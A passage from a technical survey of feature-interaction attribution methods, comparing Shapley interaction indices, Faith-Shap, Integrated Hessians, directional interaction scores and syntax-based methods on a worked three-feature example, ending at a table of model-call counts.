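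The disagreement about a and b in the new function is real. Without p, switching them on doesn't change the output, so the baseline condition requires a score of zero. With p present, their effects overlap by 1. Which of these facts the coefficient reflects depends on the baseline. With (1,1,1) as the baseline and (0,0,0) as the input being explained, the output would be 5 with both children, 4 without a, 3 without b and 1 without either. The coefficient of {a,b} would then be 1 − 4 − 3 + 5 = −1 instead of 0.

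### Three rules for passing coefficients down

The three best-known indices average a set's joint effect over different contexts. For a pair of features, the joint effect is a difference computed from four model outputs. ArchDetect squares this difference, but the indices keep its sign.

The *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, extends the Shapley value's average over orders of arrival to larger sets. For a set S among n features, it is

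$$\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

where Δ_S v(T) is the joint effect of S when the features in T are also present, computed with the same alternating signs as the Möbius coefficient. With three features, a pair has two contexts, one without the third feature and one with it, and each has a weight of one half. In terms of Möbius coefficients, a set S receives 1/(|T| − |S| + 1) of the coefficient of every set T that contains it. A three-way coefficient therefore gives one half to each of its pairs and one third to each of its features. The index doesn't depend on a maximum order, and its scores for single features are the ordinary Shapley values.

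The *Shapley-Taylor index* of Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal assigns each Möbius coefficient up to the maximum order to its own set. It divides each higher-order coefficient equally among the subsets of exactly the maximum order. At order two, a three-way coefficient gives one third to each of its three pairs and nothing to single features. As an average over contexts, the index gives more weight to those with few other features present. For a pair in the example, the context without the third feature has weight two thirds, and the context with it has weight one third.

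Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. Ordinary Shapley values are the best fit, in a certain weighted sense, when one predicts v(S) by adding up the scores of the features in S. *Faith-Shap* adds scores for larger sets, up to the maximum order ℓ, and minimises

$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell}E_T\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

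Here E_T is the score of set T. Faith-Shap's fit must be exact when no features are present and when all of them are. With three features, the other six combinations have equal weight. Like the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap leaves coefficients up to the maximum order in place, but it passes the coefficients of larger sets to all smaller sets up to that order, and some of the shares can be negative.

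The shares below show what one three-way or four-way coefficient contributes to smaller sets when the maximum order is two:

| Index | Three-way: each pair | Three-way: each feature | Four-way: each pair | Four-way: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

Under Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the shares of a coefficient add up to 1. Under the Shapley interaction index, the four features in a four-way set together receive the set's whole coefficient, and the six pairs together receive another two times the coefficient. The excess grows with the size of the set, because the pairs inside a set of t features together receive t/2 times its coefficient.

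### The axioms each index keeps

All three indices satisfy the extensions of three of Shapley's axioms. By linearity, the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. By symmetry, features that the value function treats alike get the same scores. By the dummy axiom, a set that contains a feature without any effect gets zero. Completeness is the fourth. For single features these four axioms leave only one possible method, the Shapley value. For larger sets they leave many, so each index needs something more:

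| Property | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry, dummy | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness over all scored sets | no | yes | yes |
| Recursion | yes | no | no |
| Interaction distribution | no | yes | no |
| Best weighted fit to v | no | no | yes |

Recursion defines the score of {a,b} as a's score when b is always present minus a's score when b is always absent. In the new function, a's Shapley value in a game between p and a is 0.5 when b is always present and 1 when b is always absent, so the pair gets −0.5. Interaction distribution is the rule that larger coefficients go only to sets of the maximum order.

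Tsai and colleagues consider both of these axioms less natural than Shapley's originals and think faithfulness is a better addition. This is partly a matter of taste. Faithfulness requires the scores to give the best fit to the model's output when some features are missing. That is useful for predicting those outputs, but it doesn't specifically protect the meaning of a single score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one best method exists, because different combinations of sensible axioms lead to different methods.

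### The three-feature example at order two

For the original function, p + 2pa + 3pb, all three indices give {p,a} a score of 2, {p,b} a score of 3 and {a,b} a score of 0, because there is no higher-order coefficient to pass down. They differ only in the scores of single features. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give p, a and b their main effects of 1, 0 and 0, so the single and pair scores add up to 6. The Shapley interaction index gives them 3.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 6 on their own and to 11 with the pair scores.

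The new term changes the pairs:

| Pair | Joint effect, third feature absent | Joint effect, third feature present | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, a | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 5/3 | 1.5 |
| p, b | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 8/3 | 2.5 |
| a, b | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1/3 | −0.5 |

The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap agree on the pairs because there are only three features. A four-way coefficient would give each pair 1/3 under one and 3/10 under the other, as the shares above show. The scores for single features, and the totals, are:

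| Feature or total | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 19/6 | 1 | 7/6 |
| a | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| b | 7/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total of single features | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total of pairs | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 5 | 5 |

A negative term raises Faith-Shap's scores for all three single features. The term subtracts one half from each of the three pairs, removing 1.5 in total when only 1 should be removed. Adding 1/6 to each feature's score corrects for the extra 0.5.

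In the Shapley interaction index, the single-feature scores already divide all the credit, so the pair scores count part of it again. Subtracting half of each pair's score from each of its two members' scores removes this repetition. The single-feature scores then change from 19/6, 2/3 and 7/6 to 7/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which are the same as Faith-Shap's. The two methods' scores would no longer match exactly if there were a four-way coefficient.

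### Why the two children now have a score together

In the original function a and b did not interact, but now they do. With p present, switching a on raises the output by 2 if b is absent (from 1 to 3) and by 1 if b is present (from 4 to 5), so the interaction is in the function itself, not only in the way an index divides credit. A three-way interaction also requires all of its pairs to be interactions, so the term −pab makes {a,b} an interaction. In general, when each feature is either present or absent, the members of a set interact exactly when the set, or a larger set containing it, has a non-zero Möbius coefficient.

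A score of −0.5 is still easy to misread because it averages 0 without p and −1 with p. Someone who sees only the pairwise scores cannot tell whether a and b always overlap slightly or overlap fully only when their parent is present. Raising the maximum order to three resolves this ambiguity in this example, because Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap then both return the Möbius coefficients, which are −1 for {p,a,b} and 0 for {a,b}.

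Even the sign of an interaction score can depend on the index. Suppose a and b also reinforced each other slightly without p, adding 0.4ab to the function. The pair {a,b} would then get 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 under the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, but 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07 under Shapley-Taylor. For the same model and input, the children would appear to overlap under the first two indices but to reinforce each other under Shapley-Taylor.

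### How well do the scores predict the output?

One can test the scores by adding up those of all sets whose members are present and comparing the sum with the output. This is what Faith-Shap optimises. For the function with the three-way term:

| Features present | p | a | b | p, a | p, b | a, b | p, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 3.67 | −0.33 | 5 |
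| Faith-Shap | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.83 | 3.83 | −0.17 | 5 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 5.33 | 6.83 | 1.33 | 8.5 |

Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 in each of the six intermediate cases. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but off by 1/3 for each pair, so its total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap fits better overall, but it gives a and b credit of 1/6 each by themselves, even though neither does anything without p. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives each child zero credit alone.

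Tsai and colleagues argue that the difference can be much larger. In their example, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair of people present reduces the result by q. They consider it reasonable for each person to score about 1 and each pair about −q. The indices at order two give:

| Index | Person, q = 0.1 | Pair, q = 0.1 | Person, q = 0.2 | Pair, q = 0.2 |
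|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

For q = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives pairs a positive score, which suggests that people work better in pairs, although every pair lowers the result once the task is under way. The score is positive mainly because two people with nobody else present raise the result from 0 to 1.9, and Shapley-Taylor gives this context more weight than the other interaction scores do. For q = 0.2, the full team produces nothing, and Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, even though smaller teams are productive.

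The example is a good argument for Faith-Shap when an explanation should describe the model's general behaviour. It is less convincing as proof that Shapley-Taylor is wrong, because one person alone does produce nothing. The indices measure different things, and the example exaggerates the gap between them because the output jumps when a second person arrives.

### Integrated Hessians

The indices above use only the outputs with each feature fully present or fully absent. Gradient-based methods also look at what happens in between. *Integrated Gradients* follows the straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way:

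$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

With a baseline of zeros, this divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets one third of x₁x₂² and x₂ gets two thirds. For 2pa, each feature gets half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the proportional split fairer than the Shapley value's equal split when the exponents differ.

*Integrated Hessians*, a method of Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee, applies Integrated Gradients twice. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe the first step as an operation that turns the model into a new function, namely the contribution of one feature at every possible input. In the three-feature example, with f read as a formula that also accepts fractions, p's contribution is

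p + pa + 1.5pb

The second step divides this function among the features again. At the input, p gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, a gets 0.5 and b gets 0.75. Doing the same for a and b completes the table:

| | p | a | b | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The table adds up to 6, and each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score, which in this example is also its Shapley value. The table therefore shows how much of p's 3.5 involves each child, which the single score doesn't show. Butler and colleagues keep the two entries for a pair separate, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add them, which gives {p,a} a score of 1 and {p,b} a score of 1.5.

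Both scores are half the corresponding Möbius coefficient. For a product in which feature i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents add up to M, the rule is

$$\text{pair } \{i,j\}:\ \frac{2m_im_j}{M^2},\qquad \text{feature } i:\ \frac{m_i^2}{M^2}$$

In 2pa, the pair gets half the credit and each feature gets a quarter on the diagonal. The diagonal entry for a alone is therefore 0.5, although a has no effect unless p is present, so the diagonal does not measure main effects. Adding −pab subtracts 2/9 from each pair and 1/9 from each diagonal entry, so {a,b} gets −2/9 and the total is again 5, which is correct.

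Lundstrom and Razaviyayn see the diagonal share as a defect and propose a correction. It assigns main effects and pairwise terms entirely to their own sets and uses the Integrated Hessians rule only for terms with three or more features. This restores the scores of 1, 2 and 3 in the original example. In the version with −pab, p gets 8/9, a and b each get −1/9, and the pairs get 16/9, 25/9 and −2/9. They also describe Sum of Powers, which distributes larger terms only among sets of the maximum order, in proportion to the exponents. For pab, where all exponents are 1, it agrees with Shapley-Taylor and gives each pair one third.

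Using gradients makes a difference if the model contains pa² instead of pa. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the two functions agree whenever each feature is fully present or absent, so none of the Shapley-based indices can distinguish them. Integrated Hessians can, and for pa² it gives 4/9 to the pair, 4/9 to a and 1/9 to p. This sensitivity is helpful if intermediate values of a mean something, as they may for a temperature. It is harder to justify for a word that is either in the sentence or not.

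The method also needs second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and its interactions occur where the linear pieces meet. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation avoids the problem, but the explanation is then of a slightly different function.

Butler and colleagues tested the approach on the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈, where x₆ is a shared parent that interacts with x₅ and also with x₇ and x₈. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 noisy samples and report that the second-order and third-order scores recovered the interactions in the formula. A method that merges overlapping sets would have put x₅, x₆, x₇ and x₈ in one group. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single smooth function with eight independent inputs, and the fitted model is probably closer to the formula's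 structure than most trained networks would be. On a BERT language model, Tsai and colleagues found that Integrated Hessians gave higher scores to punctuation marks and to the diagonal.

### Does non-additivity measure a contribution?

Tsang and colleagues object to using any of these scores as attributions. They accept that non-additivity shows whether features interact, and ArchDetect uses it for that purpose. But they consider an interaction's importance to be different from its contribution to the output, and the Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians treat the two as the same.

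In the main example, from a film review, the words "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction although both are negative. Suppose "bad" alone changes the sentiment score by −2, "awful" alone by −3, and both together by −4. Subtracting the individual effects from the joint effect gives an interaction of −4 + 2 + 3 = +1, while ArchAttribute gives the pair its joint effect, −4.

Tsang and colleagues support the objection by measuring how well each method's highest and lowest scores correlated with human ratings of the sentiment of individual phrases. They used sentences from a dataset that included these ratings. Methods without a practical way to score larger sets scored only pairs.

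| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 |

The large gap shows that an interaction score is a poor estimate of a phrase's sentiment, because the score excludes, by design, what the words do separately. The raters judged each phrase as a whole, which corresponds to the effect of all its words together. A fairer test would add the scores of the single words to the score of the pair before comparing the total with the rating.

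The same difference in purpose underlies two arguments about axioms. Tsang and colleagues point out that Shapley-Taylor, the Shapley interaction index and Integrated Hessians violate Set Attribution. For p + 2pa + b, this axiom requires {p,a} to get 3, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1 to p and 2 to the pair. The total is the same, and only the placement of the 1 differs. Tsai and colleagues observe that Archipelago violates the dummy axiom, because ArchAttribute gives {p,z} the main effect of p even if z has no effect on the model. That would be a mistake for an interaction score, but it is correct for a joint effect, and ArchDetect would not put z and p in one set anyway.

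Defenders of interaction scores can reply that the +1 for "bad, awful" is informative, because it means the second word changes the output less than it would alone. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, attribute negative interactions to overlapping roles or to an output near its limit. Their cases concern features that raise the output. For words that lower it, the same overlap produces a positive sign. ArchAttribute's −4 does not reveal the overlap, because two words that contribute −2 each and don't interact would also score −4.

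Tsai and colleagues interpret their own results this way when explaining a BERT model that predicts whether a film review is positive. In a negative review, "headache" and "instead" had negative scores separately and a joint score of +0.396, which they attribute to the phrase having less effect than the sum of its words. In a positive review, "never" and "forgot" also had negative scores separately, but their joint score was +0.818 because together they mean something favourable that neither word conveys alone. Although the first pair is a case of overlap and the second a reversal of meaning, their scores have the same signs, so a display of only the joint scores would make them look alike. The objection is justified for that kind of display.

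Overlap can also cause problems for single-feature scores. Chang and colleagues consider a function in which three features can each raise the output to 6 and a fourth can raise it to 7, with only the largest value counting. The fourth feature has a Shapley value of only 2.5, because any of the others can raise the output almost as much. They propose ignoring negative interactions, which raises its score to 7 but gives up completeness. They warn that this may be misleading where a fall in the output is meaningful. In the "bad, awful" example, the result would also depend on the direction of the scale, since the interaction is −1 and is ignored when explaining the negative-sentiment score, but is +1 and is kept when explaining the positive-sentiment score.

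A more general reply is to report scores for the single words as well as the pair. With Möbius coefficients, "bad" gets −2, "awful" −3 and the pair +1, which sum to ArchAttribute's −4. Any set's joint effect is the sum of the coefficients inside it, so these coefficients determine ArchAttribute's scores and also show what makes them up. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the same three numbers for two words. In longer texts, if the maximum order is two, they recover joint effects only approximately. For {p,a}, they give 2.67 and 2.83, while the true value is 3.

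This reply works for the Shapley interaction index only with a correction. The index's scores are −1.5 for "bad", −2.5 for "awful" and +1 for the pair. They add up to −3 because the scores for the two words already include the interaction.

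## Can a score show which feature is the parent?

The Shapley-based pair scores in the previous section all average the joint effect of two features. Swapping the features only changes the order in which two of the four outputs are subtracted, so the effect stays the same and the scores have no direction. In the three-feature example with b absent, a adds 0 to the output without p and 2 with it, while p adds 1 without a and 3 with it. Both differences are 2, so a pair score of 2 can't show whether a depends on p or p depends on a.

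The numbers before subtraction are more informative because they show that only p has an effect on its own. A directed score has to keep some of this information.

The information needed to identify the parent depends on what "parent" means. If it means the feature with several partners, symmetric scores are enough, because p interacts with both a and b, while a and b interact only with p. If it means the feature without which another has no effect, we also need to know what each feature does alone. This second definition does not identify a parent in the function 2pa, because neither feature has an effect without the other.

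Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labels a feature by comparing what its value adds to a random background case with what it adds to the input being explained. A feature is "amplified" if its effect is stronger in the input. It is "gated" if its effect is weaker or absent there and the other features do not make up for the loss.

Suppose the background contains each of the example's eight combinations equally often. At the input (1,1,1), all three features are amplified. At (0,1,1), where p is absent, a and b are gated and p is still amplified. So the labels distinguish the parent from its children, but only at an input where the parent is absent, and they don't show which feature is the partner.

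In Oh's tests on known functions, interaction values alone never distinguished gating from substitution, where other features already supply the effect. The labels identified the two in 74% to 76% of cases. Labels computed from Shapley interaction values did about as well overall, so the improvement comes from looking at the separate effects rather than from a better measure of interactions.

### Importance when another feature is present

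Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, start from the Shapley value of feature i and keep only the terms in which feature j is already present:

$$E_{i\mid j}=\sum_{\substack{S\ni j\\ i\notin S}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

An arrow from j to i represents this score. With three features, the weight is 1/6 when only j is present and 1/3 when the third feature is present too. The arrow from a to p has a score of 3/6 + 6/3 = 2.5, and the arrow from p to a has a score of 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.

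In their graph, a missing arrow means redundancy. For the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", no arrow connects "worst" and "awful" in either direction, so each makes the other redundant. An arrow runs from "surprisingly" to "worst" but not back, so "surprisingly" loses its influence when "worst" is present. Words with only incoming arrows count as the most influential.

A parent like p does not fit this reading well. Its presence gives a and b their influence instead of removing it, and none of the arrows in the example is missing. The result also depends on the baseline. If we explain the input (0,0,0) against the baseline (1,1,1), changing a has no effect once p has changed to 0. The arrow from p to a disappears, and a now counts as redundant, even though the function is the same.

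Subtracting the two directions shows where the asymmetry comes from:

$$E_{i\mid j}-E_{j\mid i}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The output with both features present cancels out, leaving a comparison of how much each feature contributes without the other. An arrow can therefore get a nonzero score even when its two features don't interact. For the additive function 3.5p + a + 1.5b, every arrow into p gets 1.75, every arrow into a gets 0.5 and every arrow into b gets 0.75. Each score is half the Shapley value of the feature the arrow points to.

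Masoomi and colleagues rank features with PageRank, which is based on a random walk along the arrows. In the additive function, a walk without restarts spends 43% of its time at p, 33% at b and 24% at a. The rounded percentages are the same for the three-feature example, so this ranking can't distinguish a parent from an independent feature with a large effect.

A child with a strong effect of its own can even reverse the direction. Adding 5a to the example leaves every interaction unchanged, but the arrow from p to a rises from 1 to 3.5, which exceeds the 2.5 from a to p.

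Masoomi and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with up to 500 cases from each. In one test they masked the features that their graph marked as redundant, then masked the remaining features instead:

| Dataset | Redundant features masked | Accuracy | Other features masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPDGene (gene expression) | 1.5% | 99.5 | 98.5% | 62.7 |
| CIFAR10 (images) | 6.2% | 94.6 | 93.8% | 15.0 |
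| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 77.7% | 100.0 | 22.3% | 13.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.5% | 100.0 | 96.5% | 54.0 |
| Census | 23.8% | 100.0 | 76.2% | 82.0 |
| Divorce | 22.2% | 100.0 | 77.8% | 51.5 |
| Drug | 43.5% | 100.0 | 56.5% | 48.5 |

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the two columns often show the effects of removing very different shares of the features. On IMDB, masking any 3.5% of the words would probably do little harm, and masking 96.5% would nearly always do some. MNIST is the convincing case, since removing more than three quarters of the features changed nothing, while removing the rest ruined the predictions.

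Another test masked random members of groups that are interchangeable according to the graph. This hardly affected accuracy, which fell more when the groups were built from symmetric indices. Masoomi and colleagues conclude that direction is critical for finding such groups. However, they built the symmetric groups by the same rule, in which a score near zero means redundancy. A symmetric score of zero means that the effects of two features add up, and both features may be essential. In 3.5p + a + 1.5b, all pair scores are zero, so all three features would count as interchangeable under the rule. The comparison shows that the rule does not suit symmetric indices, but it doesn't establish that direction makes the difference.

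### A directed score with a symmetric formula

Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, subtract what i adds without j from what it adds with j. Their asymmetric Shapley interaction value for single words is

$$\phi_j(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{n!}\Bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})+v(T)\Bigr]$$

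The bracket is again the symmetric joint effect, here with the words in T also present. The weight depends only on the size of T, which stays the same when i and j are swapped, so the formula gives the same number in both directions. In the example it gives 1 for p and a, 1.5 for p and b, and 0 for a and b. The paper's equivalent form, which averages over orders of arrival, doubles these numbers but is also symmetric. The score is symmetric for groups of words too if each group counts as one player, as the paper's text specifies.

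The published scores nevertheless differ by direction. In "you might not buy the ideas", the arrow from "might" to "not" gets 0.044 and the reverse arrow 0.015. The formula cannot produce this difference, so it must come from sampling error, as Lu and colleagues estimated each score from 500 samples, or from code that departs from the formula. They attribute it to "might" conveying little evidence for a negative review compared with "not", which is sensible as a description of the words but cannot explain why the scores differ.

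Their main test ranked words by PageRank, deleted the top 20% and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. They used two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and Yelp-2, and two language models. A larger fall is better:

| Method | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | Yelp-2, BERT | Yelp-2, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, range over four versions | 0.148–0.193 | 0.166–0.429 | 0.111–0.121 | 0.061–0.153 |
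| Best of five competitors | 0.106 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.055 |
| Masoomi and colleagues | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.027 |

The new score had the best result in every column, although the Yelp-2 results rest on only 100 reviews. Direction probably isn't the reason, because a random walk on an undirected graph with positive weights already ranks features with strong links higher. The four versions differ only in how they replace missing words, and for RoBERTa on SST-2 this choice alone moved the result from 0.166 to 0.429. The formula's weights may also matter, since they favour contexts in which many other words are present more than the Shapley interaction index does.

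### Asymmetric interactions as an error analysis

Lu's 2025 follow-up, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, redefines the arrow from j to i as the average joint effect of i and j minus the average joint effect of j with other groups of features. The paper measures these effects on the logarithm of the predicted probability. The first term is symmetric, as before, so any direction comes from the subtracted term.

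If we treat f as such a logarithm, the average to subtract is 2.5 for p, 1 for a and 1.5 for b. This gives the following arrows, next to those of the other two methods:

| Arrow | Masoomi and colleagues | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | Lu, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p to a | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| a to p | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| p to b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| b to p | 2.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a to b | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b to a | 0.67 | 0 | −1.5 |

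The 2025 arrows point towards p because p has the strongest interactions on average. This identifies p as the feature with several partners, but the symmetric scores already showed that. The subtraction also puts negative arrows between a and b, although a and b do not interact.

Lu uses these arrows to explain why a word's Shapley value is sometimes misleading. A BERT model classified "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu's reference ranking put "plot" second among the words that contributed to that result. To measure what "plot" adds to "is fun but", the method replaces the missing words with generated ones. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a negative probability of 0.035 and "practice is fun but brief" one of 0.515, so "plot" seems to make the review much less negative. Lu attributes the error to "practice", which is meant to represent a missing word but itself interacts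 with the other words.

The proposed remedy multiplies the model's output for the sentence with the replacement by a number between 0 and 1, which is highest when the replacement word alone leaves the model undecided. It does not compute any arrows. On SST-2, this raised the average rank correlation with one researcher's word rankings from 0.097 to 0.229 for random replacements. On SNIPS, a dataset of voice commands, the correlation rose only from 0.129 to 0.132 for random replacements and fell from 0.165 to 0.095 for generated ones.

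The remedy can also give a nonzero score to a word that has no effect. Suppose a word and its replacement both give an output of 0.8. If the multiplier is 0.5, the word still gets a score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The diagnosis that replacements are not neutral seems right, but the results provide little evidence about whether the directed scores are correct.

### Methods that receive the structure

One can take the parent from a parse tree instead of looking for it in the model. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) does this for models that predict the next word. The method averages a word's contribution over a restricted list of word sets. At each level of the dependency tree, an allowed set contains all words from higher levels and any selection of words from that level. The method can add a word to allowed sets from its own level and from higher levels.

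With p as the root and a and b below it, p can join only the empty set and gets 1. Feature a can join the empty set, {p} and {p,b}, where it adds 0, 2 and 2, so it gets 4/3. Other trees give other scores for the same function:

| Root of the tree, with the other two below it | p | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.33 |
| a | 3.33 | 0 | 1 | 4.33 |
| b | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 4.33 |

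The tree with the right parent gives p its lowest score. We can't tell from the scores which tree matches the function, and even their totals are the same for every tree. The method uses only each word's level, not its parent, so two words on the same level have the same allowed partners whether or not they share a parent.

The totals also fall short of 6 because the scores use a restricted average. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not complete, but attribute this to language models, in which adding a word can lower the output. That can't explain the shortfall in the example, where adding a feature never lowers the output.

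They tested explanations by keeping only the top-ranked half of the words and measuring the change in the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words. Lower is better. A variant of the method divides each score by the word's level in the tree:

| Method | Mistral 7B: Negation | Generics | ROCStories | GPT-2: Negation | Generics | ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
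| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted by level | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral 7B, but ordinary methods did better on GPT-2. Oddly, sampled Shapley values did worse than a random ranking on Mistral 7B and much better than one on GPT-2. This makes it hard to attribute the gain on Mistral 7B to grammar. The experiments don't include a run with wrong trees of the same shape, which would help because a method that benefits from syntax should do worse when the syntax is wrong. They also depend on an automatic parser, and Amara and colleagues recommend the method only for English sentences with simple grammar.

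Another experiment used 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80% of them. Amara and colleagues conclude that the model reasons differently from people. But SyntaxShap could also have overrated the negation, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) scores phrases from a constituency parse, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. "Directional" refers to the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes when all features of a group move together, and not to a direction from parent to child. The method integrates this derivative from the baseline to the input, takes the absolute value and scales the results for all groups to add up to 1. A phrase's score is the sum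 of these shares, called dividends, for all groups inside it.

The derivative for a group is the sum of its members' Integrated Gradients scores, divided by the length of the group's change from baseline to input. The dividend for {p,a} is therefore proportional to (3.5 + 1)/√2. The additive function 3.5p + a + 1.5b has the same Integrated Gradients scores, so it gets the same dividends for every group. Sikdar and colleagues intend a group's dividend to measure the importance of its interaction, but the dividends are the same for this additive function, which has no interactions.

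An example from Sikdar and colleagues suggests that group dividends can also be tiny. In "Frenetic but not really funny", "Frenetic" scores 0.269, "but" scores 0.137, and the phrase "Frenetic but" scores 0.407. The other phrases in the sentence also score within 0.001 of the sum of their parts. Sikdar and colleagues evaluated their method qualitatively, using examples in which a negative phrase outweighs a positive one, but a sum of word scores can also show this.

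The parse also determines which pairs can appear. Phrases in a constituency tree are either nested or separate, so p can form a two-word phrase with a or with b, but not with both. The definition would allow both pairs, because the family of groups only has to include the single features and the whole input.

### Direction and causes

Even a correct directed score describes the model, not the causal relations between features. The function p + 2pa + 3pb is the same whether p causes a in the world, a causes p or the two are unrelated. Masoomi and colleagues say that their method learns asymmetric interactions "rather than causal dependencies".

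In 2020, Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders of arrival that put causes before effects. If p comes first in the example, p gets 1, a gets 2 and b gets 3. If a and b come first, p gets 6 and a and b get 0. The shares add up to 6 in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the causal graph the user supplies.

The order in which features are added can also change what a score means. *cc-Shapley* (2026) considers a model that predicts the outcome as well as the data allow, and a feature X connected to the outcome only through another feature M. If X affects M and M affects the outcome, X is added first and gets credit for what it predicts. If the outcome affects M and M affects X, M is added first and X gets no credit because it adds nothing to the prediction, even though X may be as informative on its own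 as in the first case.

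## How much computation do overlapping sets require?

All the scores so far use model outputs with some features switched off, and each combination of features requires a separate run of the model. The three-feature example has eight combinations. Each extra feature doubles that number, so n features have 2ⁿ combinations.

### Counting model calls

Archipelago skips most of these combinations. To test every pair while all other features are absent, ArchDetect needs the output with no features, with each feature alone and with each pair. For 14 features, that takes 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 model calls. Testing the pairs while all other features are present takes another 106, for a total of 212, or n² + n + 2 for n features. The number grows only quadratically because, as Tsang and colleagues note, most outputs are used for several pairs. ArchAttribute adds at most one call for each merged set of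 three or more features.

Computing exact Shapley interaction scores for 14 features requires the model's output for all 16,384 combinations of those features. Even a single pair requires all of them, because the index averages the pair's joint effect over 4,096 sets of other features and uses four outputs for each set. The same outputs can then be used to score the other pairs without calling the model again.

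| Features | ArchDetect | Exact Shapley interaction scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
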